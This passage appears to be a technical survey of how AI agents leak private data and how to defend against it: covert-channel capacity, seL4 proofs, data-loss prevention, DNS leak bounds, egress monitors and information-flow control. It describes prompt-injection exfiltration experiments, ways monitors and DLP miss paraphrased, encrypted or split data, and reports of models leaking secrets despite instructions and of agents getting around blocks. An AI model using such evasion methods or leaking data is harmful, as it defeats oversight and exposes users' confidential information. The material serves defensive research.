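Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, connected this measure to the idea of noninterference. If one user does not interfere with another, no information flows between them, provided the first user's actions are independent of everyone else's. The converse is false. Millen's example is a machine that stores a single bit, which any of three users can flip. Suppose that one user is the sender and another looks at the bit, and let q be the probability that everyone except the sender flips it an even number of times in total.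 The capacity is then

C = 1 − H(q)

bits per look, where H(q) is the entropy of an event with probability q. If the others never touch the bit, q is 1 and the receiver learns a full bit. At q = 0.9 the capacity is about 0.53 bits, and at q = 0.5 it is zero, because the others' flips hide the sender's completely. The machine is the same in all three cases. Capacity therefore depends on the environment, just as the set of readers does.

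However, other users' activity is not a reliable protection against a leak, because a receiver who knows or controls what those users do recovers the full bit. Gligor recommends calculating the maximum rate as if only the sender and receiver were using the system, although other activity can reduce that rate by as much as 75%.

### Why a low rate can still be too much

The Orange Book's limits give little protection to short secrets. At 1 bit per second, the guideline's upper limit for most applications, a 128-bit encryption key leaks in 2 minutes and 8 seconds. At 0.1 bits per second, the rate below which the guideline does not call for auditing, it leaks in 21 minutes and 20 seconds. The limits are much more useful for large files, since a one-megabyte document would take about 93 days to leak at 1 bit per second.

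The limits also apply to each channel separately, so a hundred channels that each carry 0.9 bits per second are acceptable, even though together they could carry 90. The Orange Book does not require developers to consider such combinations, although Gligor advises doing so when assessing the threats to a particular installation.

Even a capacity of zero does not guarantee safety. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a channel that carries one bit at a time without error, but takes twice as long for each bit as for the one before. The first bit takes 1 tick of the clock, the second 2, the third 4 and the fourth 8. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the long-run rate is

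C = lim n / (2ⁿ − 1) = 0 as n grows.

Yet the channel delivers 4 bits in 15 ticks, enough to identify one item out of 16. Ten bits take 1,023 ticks, and a 128-bit key would take longer than anyone could wait. Capacity is a long-run average, so it is a poor guide to how fast the first few bits arrive. A channel that delivers 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards also has a capacity of zero.

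Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. The people responsible for a system decide whether they can tolerate the leak of an n-bit message in time τ with ρ per cent fidelity, and they can tighten the criterion for more sensitive data. Moskowitz and Kang do not recommend values, and the right ones would differ between a password and a customer list. Applying the criterion to an agent at least makes the operator consider how short a damaging message could be.

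Reducing a leak usually has a price. Moskowitz and Kang consider a database in which a user's update goes through only if all 15 users agree. One of them can pass information to the user making the update by choosing whether to agree. The system can obscure this by adding random refusals, but these also block honest updates. Their model gives these results:

| Chance that each user refuses | Average attempts per honest update | Capacity in bits per attempt |
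|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 28 | 0.03 |

The leak shrinks but never quite disappears, and the database becomes almost unusable. The same researchers developed a better design, a "pump" that stores messages on their way from a less secret system to a more secret one. It confirms receipt after a partly random delay based on the recipient's recent speed. They report that this makes it hard to leak even short messages quickly, and that it doesn't slow the system much. They still argue, from examples rather than a proof, that designers can never completely eliminate covert channels from high-assurance systems, because reliable software needs confirmations and these reveal something about the recipient.

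### What the seL4 proof covers

Results for storage channels are now much better than Lampson expected. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory, scheduling and communication between programs. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) completed a machine-checked proof that the microkernel enforces rules on information flow. The person who sets up the system divides programs into partitions and decides which partitions may send information to which. The theorem, a form of noninterference, rules out all other flows through storage channels in the proof's model of the system.

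The proof applies to the kernel's actual 8,830 lines of C code. It assumes that all programs in the partitions are malicious and working together, so it would also apply to an agent completely under an attacker's control.

The team did not have to list the channels beforehand, because the proof would fail wherever one partition's private state could affect what another sees. These failures revealed several channels, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when its last reference disappears, so a program that deleted its own reference might learn whether another partition still had one. The team ruled this out by restricting how the system is set up, and proved that the restriction was sufficient.

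The work took about 51 person-months, on top of roughly 25 person-years for an earlier proof that the code matches its specification. The result also assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 450 lines of assembly code work correctly, that devices cannot access memory directly, and that nobody can remove the communication links between partitions while the system is running. Murray and colleagues point out that if someone moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them, the proof might still succeed even though the machine leaked information.

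seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the confidentiality proof now also covers 64-bit Arm processors. It also announces a 2026 release that fixed problems in unverified configurations and followed an audit of code outside the scope of the proofs. Anthropic had reported a number of the problems. The changes were relevant to security, so users of a proved kernel still have to know exactly which parts the proof covers.

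The most important limit for agents is that the theorem does not restrict what a program sends over a permitted link. If the policy allows an agent's partition to send email, the agent can put private data in the email. A proved kernel could guarantee that the agent has no other storage channel out of its partition. That guarantee is valuable, but it does not solve the problem of the bill.

### Timing channels

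The 2013 proof does not cover timing channels because, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains, the verification does not model time. Murray and colleagues thought that ordinary hardware could not fully prevent these channels, and that the best one could do was reduce the rate at which they leak data.

Much of the difficulty comes from features that make processors fast. A processor keeps recently used data in small, quick memories called caches. When one program stops and another starts, the cache contents affect how fast the second runs, so information about what the first was doing may leak to the second.

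*Time Protection* (2018) proposed that the operating system should prevent this, and tested a version of seL4 that did so on Arm and x86 processors. This version gives each group of programs its own share of the larger caches. When it switches between groups, it clears the smaller caches and other leftover state, then waits until a fixed time so that how long the clearing took reveals nothing.

This only partly worked, because the processors had no way to clear some of that state. Researchers have since added the missing features to open-source RISC-V processors. *fence.t.s* (2024) reports that one new instruction closed all the timing channels measured within a processor core, including on a core that reorders instructions for speed.

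A test covers only the channels somebody thought to measure, so several of the same researchers want a proof. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) shows what such a proof needs from the hardware, and proves that any system that meets a precise set of requirements provides time protection. Its model covers a single processor core and programs that are completely isolated from each other.

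The proof for seL4 itself is not yet complete. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains that it relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software, which would specify what the operating system can clear and how long that takes. In September, *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) reported that the team's original approach had broken more than 685 existing proofs, not counting those already repaired. One-way communication between programs also still needs to be verified, and an agent that receives documents but must send nothing back would depend on it.

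Even a finished proof would cover only one computer, but an agent's tool calls usually go to services on many others.

### From leaked bits to harm

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that limiting an agent to a few leaked bits may not limit the damage. The paper revisits Lampson's bill, but the service and the owner are now AI agents that can reason about each other. The customer can no longer calculate the bill and can only check that it looks plausible. The owner can then learn at most the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of bills.

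Schroeder de Witt accepts that this limit on bits holds, but argues that harm can be out of proportion to it:

1. Some records do most of their damage through one short fact, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan.
2. Two capable agents with the same general knowledge may both realise which fact that is, without having to discuss it.
3. The channel then only has to carry the answer, which may be a single bit.

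A limit on leaked bits therefore supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic, so it does not pick out the most damaging fact.
- The sender and receiver do not share enough knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

The third condition can be very demanding. If 1% of people have an illness, the entropy of whether a given person has it is only about 0.08 bits. The operator would have to keep the total leak below that, and even then the receiver might be able to guess better than before.

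Schroeder de Witt's note is a conceptual argument and reports no experiments. It also makes ordinary programs look safer than they are. A thief can write a malicious program that picks out credit scores, although the note says a conventional program has no reason to prefer them to any other part of a record. In 1994, Moskowitz and Kang were already concerned about short, sensitive messages, and Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that researchers in quantitative information flow measure leaks by their value to an adversary. Agents are new in that they can decide what matters after seeing the data, so the thief need not know in advance what is there.

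Prompt injection weakens the second condition further. The injected text can name the fact the attacker wants, so the two sides do not have to arrive at it independently. As for whether agents would pass on such facts, *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that some current models passed on confidential information in simulated tasks even though their instructions forbade it and a monitor screened every message.

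One reply is that most harm requires leaking many bits. Someone who steals source code, a mailbox or a customer database needs nearly all of it, and a channel of 1 bit per second would be far too slow. Schroeder de Witt concedes that ordinary capacity limits often satisfy the third condition in such cases. The reply also fits much of what agents have leaked, such as the thousands of internal screenshots that Glow found.

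Slowing a covert channel does not protect everything. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the agent published its user's salary. A salary between £20,000 and £200,000, to the nearest thousand, is one of 181 possibilities and takes at most 7.5 bits to express. A mailbox contains gigabytes of material that would take too long to leak through a slow channel, but it also contains many short facts that could still get through, and its owner may not know which of them an outsider would value.

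Limiting channel capacity is therefore a reasonable defence against bulk theft but a poor one against leaks of short secrets. An operator can protect a short secret by keeping it out of the agent's context or by applying Lampson's masking rule, under which someone other than the agent determines exactly what the outsider receives.

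## Inspecting what leaves: data-loss prevention

Many agents have to read private data and write their own messages, so they can't use either of these protections. Their operators can still inspect each outgoing message with data-loss prevention (DLP) software, which blocks or reports data that looks sensitive. Unlike a permission label, DLP checks what the agent is sending each time. It can stop a leak only if it can read the data and detect that it is sensitive.

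### How DLP recognises sensitive data

Microsoft's guide to reducing false alarms in its DLP product covers four methods. Each compares outgoing data with something the company has supplied beforehand:

| Method | What the company supplies | What the software looks for | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Real values, such as customers' account numbers | Those values | A value that the agent has rounded or described |
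| Document fingerprint | A document or an empty form | The same pattern of words | A summary or paraphrase |
| Pattern | A format, such as that of a payment card number | Text in that format | Secrets with no fixed format |
| Trained classifier | Examples of a kind of document, such as contracts | Text that resembles the examples | Short extracts and unfamiliar kinds of document |

Microsoft's *Detect sensitive information documents using Document Fingerprinting* gives the example of a company that uploads an empty form so that the software can detect filled-in copies in outgoing mail. Microsoft warns that even moving a document to a newer file format can introduce small changes that prevent a 100% match. Administrators can accept partial matches, but they then have to balance missed documents against false alarms. Microsoft's *Implement document fingerprinting* adds that the method works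 best on text-based documents, so fingerprinting would probably have missed the coding agents' screenshots.

Paraphrase is a bigger problem for agents than for most software, because users want agents to reword and summarise. Suppose a confidential plan says that a company will close its Leeds office in March, and an agent tells a supplier that Leeds will need no deliveries after the winter. The message shares no distinctive phrase with the plan and contains nothing in a recognisable format, so a classifier would have to work out what the sentence implies. The agent has disclosed the closure without trying to evade detection.

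Encryption defeats all four methods, since encrypted data looks random to anyone without the key. In *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP*, Borders and Prakash concluded that DLP stops accidental leaks and leaks in plain text but is "fundamentally unable" to detect encrypted ones.

Where the software runs also affects what it can inspect. On a laptop, it can read a file before another program encrypts it, but only if the company manages that laptop. On the network, it covers every device at the site but must decrypt most web traffic before reading it. Inside a cloud service, such as a company's email system, it can read only what passes through that service. An agent that runs on its vendor's servers may bypass both laptop and network software completely, as in the ShadowLeak attack, where the outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers.

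A company can deal with this by inspecting traffic on the only route to the outside model. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company that sends its prompts to AI providers through its own gateway. The gateway combines pattern rules with a trained model, because the same number can be harmless in one context and sensitive in another. Depending on the use, it blocks a request that contains sensitive data, removes the sensitive parts, or replaces them with realistic substitutes and restores the originals in the reply. Substitution makes a false alarm less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. The paper says that DLP reduces the company's exposure but does not guarantee that every sensitive value will be caught.

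Detecting sensitive data still does not show whether sending it is a leak. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) cites the security vendor Cyberhaven, which classifies 34.8% of the data that employees submit to AI tools as sensitive. Much of that is presumably ordinary work, and it travels by the same route as deliberate theft. To tell the two apart, the software would need information about who may read the data and who will receive it, which a fixed permission label also lacks.

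### Measuring how much could be leaving

A different approach is to stop looking for secrets and limit how much information of any kind could be leaving. Borders and Prakash (2009), in *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic*, applied this to web browsing. Borders (2009), in *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content*, a patent application on the same method, explains how it works:

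1. The software predicts each web request from earlier requests, the pages that servers have sent back and the rules of the web protocol.
2. It counts only the edits needed to turn the prediction into the actual request.
3. If the user picked one of n links on a page, it adds log₂ n bits for the choice.
4. It adds a few more bits for timing, because the moment of a request can also carry information.

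Choosing among 64 links therefore counts as 6 bits. This would register the leak through the links that Claude chose to follow.

Borders tested the method on a month of browsing by ten volunteers, who made 507,505 requests. The average request was 980 bytes. Ordinary compression, using all the earlier traffic, reduced the average to 132 bytes, and the new method reduced it to 15.8. When Borders inserted a 100-kilobyte leak into a working day's traffic, it was barely noticeable in the raw volume but stood out on the new measure.

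At 15.8 bytes per request, each volunteer still sent about 27 kilobytes a day that the software could not predict. The application equates 1.3 megabytes with about 195,000 card numbers, so 27 kilobytes would hold about 4,000. This is an upper limit on what somebody could have hidden in the traffic, and there is no reason to think that the volunteers leaked anything.

Free text is the main weakness of this method when applied to agents. The software counts the full length of a blog comment because nothing in the earlier traffic predicts it. Borders and Prakash chose web browsing partly because so much of it is predictable, and noted that most of the information in an email is in the unconstrained body. An agent that mostly writes emails and comments would therefore have a very high limit.

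### A limit on name lookups

Name lookups are short and repetitive, so they suit this approach better. Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS*, measured how much information each computer could be sending to each domain through its lookups. They took the sequence of names a computer had looked up in a day, compressed it with several standard programs and kept the smallest result. Where they had the data, they did the same for the timing of the lookups and the type of record requested, then added the results together.

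The method relies on reversible compression. Fewer than 2ⁿ sequences can compress to less than n bits, so a sender that stays below n bits has fewer than 2ⁿ messages to choose from, whatever encoding it uses. If the assumed timing precision is right, the estimate can be too high but not too low. In tests with known amounts of data, it was 5% to 11% too high.

Paxson and colleagues applied the method to 230 billion lookups and confirmed 59 hidden channels. Three of the networks had records for individual computers, which is the situation the method is meant for. There it flagged any domain that could have received more than 4 kilobytes from one computer in a day:

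| Network | Days of data | Domains flagged | Confirmed hidden channels | New domains to check in a typical week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial research laboratory | 1,212 | 362 | 0 | 2.0 |
| National research laboratory | 2,565 | 433 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Supercomputer centre | 1,642 | 38 | 0 | 0.15 |

Staff at the national laboratory had set up both of its channels to get free internet access from paid Wi-Fi hotspots. Another four of the 833 flagged domains were associated with malware. Most of the rest either belonged to harmless services, such as antivirus services and software licence servers, or came from misconfigured computers. So nearly all the alarms were false, but an analyst had at most a couple to check each week. Once someone had checked a domain, the software did not flag it again. A simpler detector that added up the length of the names would have produced 200 times as many alarms.

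The 4-kilobyte limit is a compromise, because lowering it to 256 bytes would have increased the analysts' work at the industrial laboratory about fiftyfold. But 4 kilobytes a day is enough to leak 256 encryption keys of 128 bits each without raising an alarm. The limit also applies separately to each pair of computer and domain, so it does not cap the total leaving the network. Paxson and colleagues acknowledge both gaps, and point out that no detector could be expected to notice a leak of one bit a day. Like other limits on capacity, this one is much better at preventing bulk theft than the theft of a password.

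Since 2013, encrypted DNS has made lookups harder to observe. The industrial laboratory's data came from equipment that read lookups as they crossed the network. Such equipment cannot read the names in encrypted lookups, so they have to be measured at the resolver that answers them, which is possible if the company runs it. If a program uses an encrypted resolver elsewhere, the company may see only a connection to that resolver. Paxson and colleagues assumed that a compromised computer would use the site's own resolver, partly because using another would look suspicious. Encrypted lookups weaken that assumption because they can pass for ordinary web traffic.

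NIST (2026), the US standards institute, still describes DNS as a place to enforce security policy and a possible indicator of malicious activity. Its new guide recommends running an encrypted resolver inside the organisation and restricting access to public ones, according to *NIST's secure DNS deployment guide* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Red Sift. Running name resolution centrally also lets the organisation log the queries. These logs restore the view of DNS queries that the 2013 method needs, but only for agents that run on the organisation's own network.

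### Where to inspect an agent

An agent's final answer is a poor place to look for leaks of private data. In *Silent Egress*, researchers at eBay had an agent summarise web pages that contained injected instructions, and recorded what reached a test server. The agent, which used the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, sent a request to the server in 423 of 480 runs (88%), and in 95% of those runs its final answer looked harmless. It never contacted the server in 120 further runs with ordinary pages.

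The researchers then compared defences, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which the request got out |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Telling the model never to follow instructions in web content | 20 |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 30 |
| Both of these | 17 |
| A list of approved domains | 0 |
| A filter for suspicious addresses | 0 |
| A filter for words associated with secrets | 0 |
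| A filter for random-looking text | 0 |

The first two defences rely on the model behaving differently, while the last four act on the request itself. The comparison supports putting the control outside the model, but it overstates how well the outside controls work. The list of approved domains could hardly fail, because the researchers deliberately chose a test domain that was not on it. The test server's address also contained one of the address filter's trigger words.

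The results for the two content filters are harder to explain. The share of runs in which the agent attempted a request fell from 100% to 23% with one filter and to zero with the other, although both filters act only after the agent has made its request. *Silent Egress* suggests that the model avoided random-looking text when the filter was on, but does not explain how the model would have known about the filter. These two rows are therefore weak evidence for content inspection.

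Inspecting each request separately can also miss data that is spread over several requests. A check of the first request found something sensitive in 97% of runs when the data left in a single request, but in 26% when it was spread over several. Software that adds up what each destination receives over a day, as Paxson and colleagues' does, depends much less on what any one request contains.

The overall success rate may not be typical of commercial agents, because the researchers used one small model in one test system, gave it minimal instructions and placed the secrets directly in its context. Success rates in the public competition with 13 models were far lower. *Silent Egress* argues that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but it did not test any. The finding about final answers is more likely to apply to commercial agents, because any agent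 that can make web requests can send data without mentioning it to the user.

### A monitor for hidden information

A message can go to an approved recipient and contain no recognisable secret, yet still carry hidden data in the way it is written or sent. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, describes software meant to close this gap. A reference monitor is a component that every relevant action must pass through and that the monitored program cannot alter. This one checks all of an agent's outgoing text at a single point, in stages:

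- It puts the text into a standard form, removing variations that a reader would not see.
- It blocks passwords, access keys and data that the operator has marked as sensitive.
- It estimates how much hidden information the message could carry, and charges this to a budget for that destination. The budget refills at a fixed rate.
- It can reword the message, and can delay or limit what the agent sends.

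Separate components process images and audio. They leave a file unchanged if a program the operator trusts has signed it. Otherwise, they alter it in ways that people should barely notice.

Metere tested the monitor by hiding random bits in messages using known methods and measuring how many a receiver could recover. By default, the only active parts are the check for marked data and credentials and the stages that leave the visible message unchanged. The other stages only record what they would have done. In this mode, the monitor reduced the capacity of the text channels by 60.2% on average. Four channels kept their full capacity, although the monitor flagged every message that used them. With every stage active, none of the tested text channels carried measurable information.

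The two modes balance security and usability differently. Rewording everything an agent writes may spoil tables or code. Releasing messages at fixed intervals closed the timing channel in the tests, but it makes users wait. The text benchmark measures how much hidden information survives, so it cannot show how often full enforcement would damage ordinary messages.

Metere's company sells the software, and the tests cover only hiding methods that Metere implemented. Metere also sets out what the monitor does not cover:

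- An attacker who controls the computer it runs on, or a program trusted to sign images and audio.
- Interactive elements in a message and the information attached to its envelope, which would need monitors of their own.
- The single bit that an agent can always convey by choosing whether to send a message at all.

One image channel also survives with a limit of 3 bits per image by default, because removing it would ruin the picture.

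A more basic limit for office agents is that the rewording stages try to preserve a message's meaning, so they also preserve any secret in it. If an agent tells a supplier in plain English that Leeds will need no deliveries after the winter, the monitor can change the phrasing without removing the information. The monitor would help only if an earlier stage recognised the sentence as sensitive, which ordinary DLP already struggles to do.

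### Rare leaks and false alarms

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when leaks are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 outgoing actions, of which 10 are leaks, and the detector catches 99% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. It would flag about 10 leaks and about 1,000 harmless actions.

| | Leaks | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 99,990 |
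| Flagged | 9.9 | 999.9 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | 98,990.1 |

The company gets about 1,000 false alarms for 10 true ones. In general, if a fraction p of actions are leaks, the detector catches a fraction d of them and it wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, the chance that an alarm is real is

P(leak | alarm) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

which here is just under 1%. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the whole batch takes about 84 hours. Catching the last 1% of leaks would barely change this. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

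Automatically blocking every flagged action means nobody has to check them, but it also stops about 1,000 legitimate actions. Microsoft warns that restrictions on harmless content disrupt work and reduce users' trust in the product. Agents may also look for a way around the block, as the coding agents did with their screenshots.

The DNS study suggests a better way to handle a low base rate. Only 2 of its 833 flagged domains were hidden channels, a worse ratio than in the example, but the work was manageable because the software grouped billions of lookups by domain and stored earlier decisions. An operator could similarly group an agent's actions by destination, so that one decision about a regular supplier covers hundreds of emails. But a real leak to that supplier would then go unnoticed.

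Defenders of DLP can fairly reply that its main purpose is to catch accidents and make theft harder, not to stop every determined thief. *Silent Egress* gives some evidence that DLP does make theft harder. Spreading the data over several requests made it harder to recognise, but also reduced the share of runs in which anything reached the test server from 99% to 77%.

Data-loss prevention has a good chance of catching accidental leaks of data that is useful only in its exact form, such as access keys and card numbers. A careless agent has no reason to disguise these, so a pattern or exact match can find them. Accidental leaks of plans, diagnoses and opinions about customers are harder to catch, because an agent may reword these as thoroughly as a thief would, even without meaning to hide them.

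## Labels that follow the data: information-flow control

Data-loss prevention software will probably miss a confidential plan that an agent has reworded. Information-flow control (IFC) doesn't have to recognise the plan, because it labels the plan when the agent opens it and puts the same label on whatever the agent writes with the plan in its context. When the agent makes a tool call, IFC compares that label with the destination. It can therefore allow a call with one document and block the same call with another, whereas a permission label such as an MCP hint is the same for both calls.

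### Denning's lattice

The standard model dates from 1976, when Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, assigned every file, variable and user to a security class. An arrow shows where information may go, so A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. A second symbol, ⊕, gives the class of anything computed from two inputs. If a program computes a value from inputs of classes A₁ to Aₙ and stores it in a place of class B, security requires that

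A₁ ⊕ A₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B

The combined class on the left is the join of the inputs' classes, which is the least restrictive class that is at least as restrictive as each of them. For instance, in a system with medical, financial and criminal records, a report based on medical and financial records carries both marks and can go only to places cleared for both. Classes that combine in this way form a lattice, which means that a sequence of steps is secure if each step is, so software can check one operation at a time.

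Information can also move without anyone copying it. Suppose b starts at 1, and a program sets it to 0 only if a is 0. Anyone who reads b afterwards learns whether a was 0, even if the program left b unchanged. Denning calls this an implicit flow. An agent creates one if it writes to a supplier only when a confidential plan mentions that supplier. Even a supplier that receives no message can then learn something about the plan.

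The model excludes covert channels such as a program's effect on the system's load. Denning also describes two ways enforcement itself can leak information. If software automatically raises a file's class, the file disappears for someone who could previously read it, and that person may infer something from the change. A program can also send its owner a number by attempting a forbidden operation that many times, if the owner can read the record of refusals. Access to the log of an agent's blocked calls therefore needs to be restricted too.

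### Comparing two lists of readers

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft present FIDES, an agent design whose labels can be sets of permitted readers. The join of two such labels is their intersection, because only someone who may read both sources may read a text based on both. With A(d) again standing for the parties allowed to read d, a text t based on d₁ and d₂ has the label

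A(t) = A(d₁) ∩ A(d₂)

and a call that sends t to the readers R passes only if R ⊆ A(t). In other words, every recipient must be allowed to read every source.

Suppose Ana and Ben are allowed to read a plan, while Ben and an outside contractor are allowed to read a budget. The agent can save to a folder that Ana and Ben share or to one that the contractor can also open.

| What the agent saves | Who may read it | Folder for Ana and Ben | Folder for Ana, Ben and the contractor |
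|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the plan | Ana, Ben | Passes | Blocked because of the contractor |
| Summary of the budget | Ben, the contractor | Blocked because of Ana | Blocked because of Ana |
| Summary of both | Ben | Blocked because of Ana | Blocked because of Ana and the contractor |

The software gets these answers right only if its list of each folder's readers is correct. If the contractor has access to the second folder through a group that the list omits, both lists contain only Ana and Ben, so the software allows the summary of the plan. In their tests, Costa and colleagues treated the addresses of an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. That works for personal addresses but not for mailing lists.

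### Keeping untrusted text from the planner

Checking who may read data limits where it can go, but an attacker can still use an injected instruction to choose which of the permitted actions the agent takes. These systems therefore add a second label, trusted or untrusted, and anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted. Once a stranger's email enters the context, the agent can no longer take consequential actions such as paying a bill.

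An agent under that rule would be of little use if it had to read every email itself. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. One plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, turns this idea into a program. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how it works:

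1. The planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the environment, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. Where the program calls for it, the interpreter passes untrusted text to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers.
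4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the security policy.

A malicious email can change what a variable contains, such as the wording of a summary, but it can't add a step to the program. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formally models this kind of agent. In that model, noninterference guarantees that changing untrusted data cannot affect any value that passes a test for being trusted.

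FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, have the quarantined model answer a question about it, or open it, which tightens the limits on the model's later actions.

The planner sometimes doesn't need to open a variable even when its next step depends on the contents. Suppose a user wants any meeting request in their latest emails added to the calendar. The quarantined model can report whether there is one, and software restricts its output to yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker can still falsify the answer but cannot fit an instruction into it.

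### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attackers' goals in four simulated settings. These are the results with GPT-4o, with task completion measured when no attack was present:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
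| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

On average across the four settings, the checks cut task completion from about 84% to 42%, and hiding data in variables raised it to 50%. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16. Without the checks, FIDES let 21 attacks through.

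The zeros depend on favourable conditions. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which a real company couldn't do in advance. They also reclassified three attacks that the benchmark had scored as successes against FIDES. They used variables only to hide untrusted data, not confidential data, so the results measure resistance to prompt injection more than how well an agent can work with documents that have many sets of readers.

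Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), another paper from Microsoft, reports that systems like CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion by up to 30%.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that all ran CaMeL. The first fetched job applicants' details from a database, the second summarised them and the third sent messages. The second agent put its summary into the instructions for the third, which treated them as its user's request. The third agent therefore trusted an instruction injected into the database and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

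On Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with a version that sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. They turned off all rules about who may read what, so these figures measure only whether an attacker can change the agents' plans. The failure resembles McCullough's result about secure components, but the cause is simpler: the data lost its label when it passed from one agent to the next.

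### Planning around the rules

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison overstates how much IFC reduces an agent's usefulness, because it compares an agent that must finish its tasks without breaking a rule with an unprotected agent that may do anything. Many products make the unprotected agent ask a person before each consequential action, so the fairer measure is how many tasks each agent finishes without needing approval.

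The PRUDENTIA agent improves on FIDES, whose planning model was not given the rules that the software enforced. PRUDENTIA gives the model the labels and the rules, and requires it to justify opening a variable. The agent can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

| Agent, using o3-mini | AgentDojo tasks completed without any approval |
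|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before consequential actions | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES when both could ask for approval (73.2% against 75.7%), but needed about half as many approvals. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, attackers diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website, but never diverted PRUDENTIA. The user's tasks in WASP were only to post a comment or upvote a post. These tasks suit PRUDENTIA's design unusually well because the agent can do them without reading untrusted text.

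PRUDENTIA's rule for sending data is looser than the one in the example with Ana and Ben. It allows a call if every recipient may read the data, or if the agent's context was trusted when it decided to make the call. Costa and colleagues explain that a disclosure decided on in a trusted context can be assumed to be intentional. That is reasonable for stopping attackers, but no attacker influenced the coding agents that posted internal screenshots in public repositories. If those agents had read only trusted material, the rule would have allowed the posts. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that IFC used this way does not protect against the model's own mistakes. A company worried about accidents would have to apply the reader check to every call and accept more interruptions.

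### Leaks without an injected instruction

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which outsiders get private information from an agent by making misleading requests. In one attack, the outsider presents the request as joint work on a shared page. In another, the outsider asks the agent to tidy a list that mixes true and invented records about someone. The agent deletes the invented records, so the outsider can infer that the remaining ones are true, even though the agent has written nothing confidential. In a third, the request and the disclosure take place on different channels.

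The FLOWSEAL defence keeps a register of sensitive records that lists their owners and permitted readers. Software outside the model tracks which records the agent has read and intercepts every call that writes or shares something. If the recipient has no standing permission, a separate model compares the proposed text with the protected records and returns only "safe" or "blocked".

| Attack | Sensitive items leaked under a detailed privacy prompt | Under FLOWSEAL |
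|---|---|---|
| Joint work on a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Tidying a list | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FLOWSEAL completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% of the best prompt-based defence. Those tasks mostly involved general advice that required no private data. When the data's owner was willing to consent, FLOWSEAL delivered only 32.7% of the information it should have shared, while the other defences delivered 61% to 86%. It often failed to ask for consent. Much of the protection therefore comes from sharing less, including with people who are entitled to the data.

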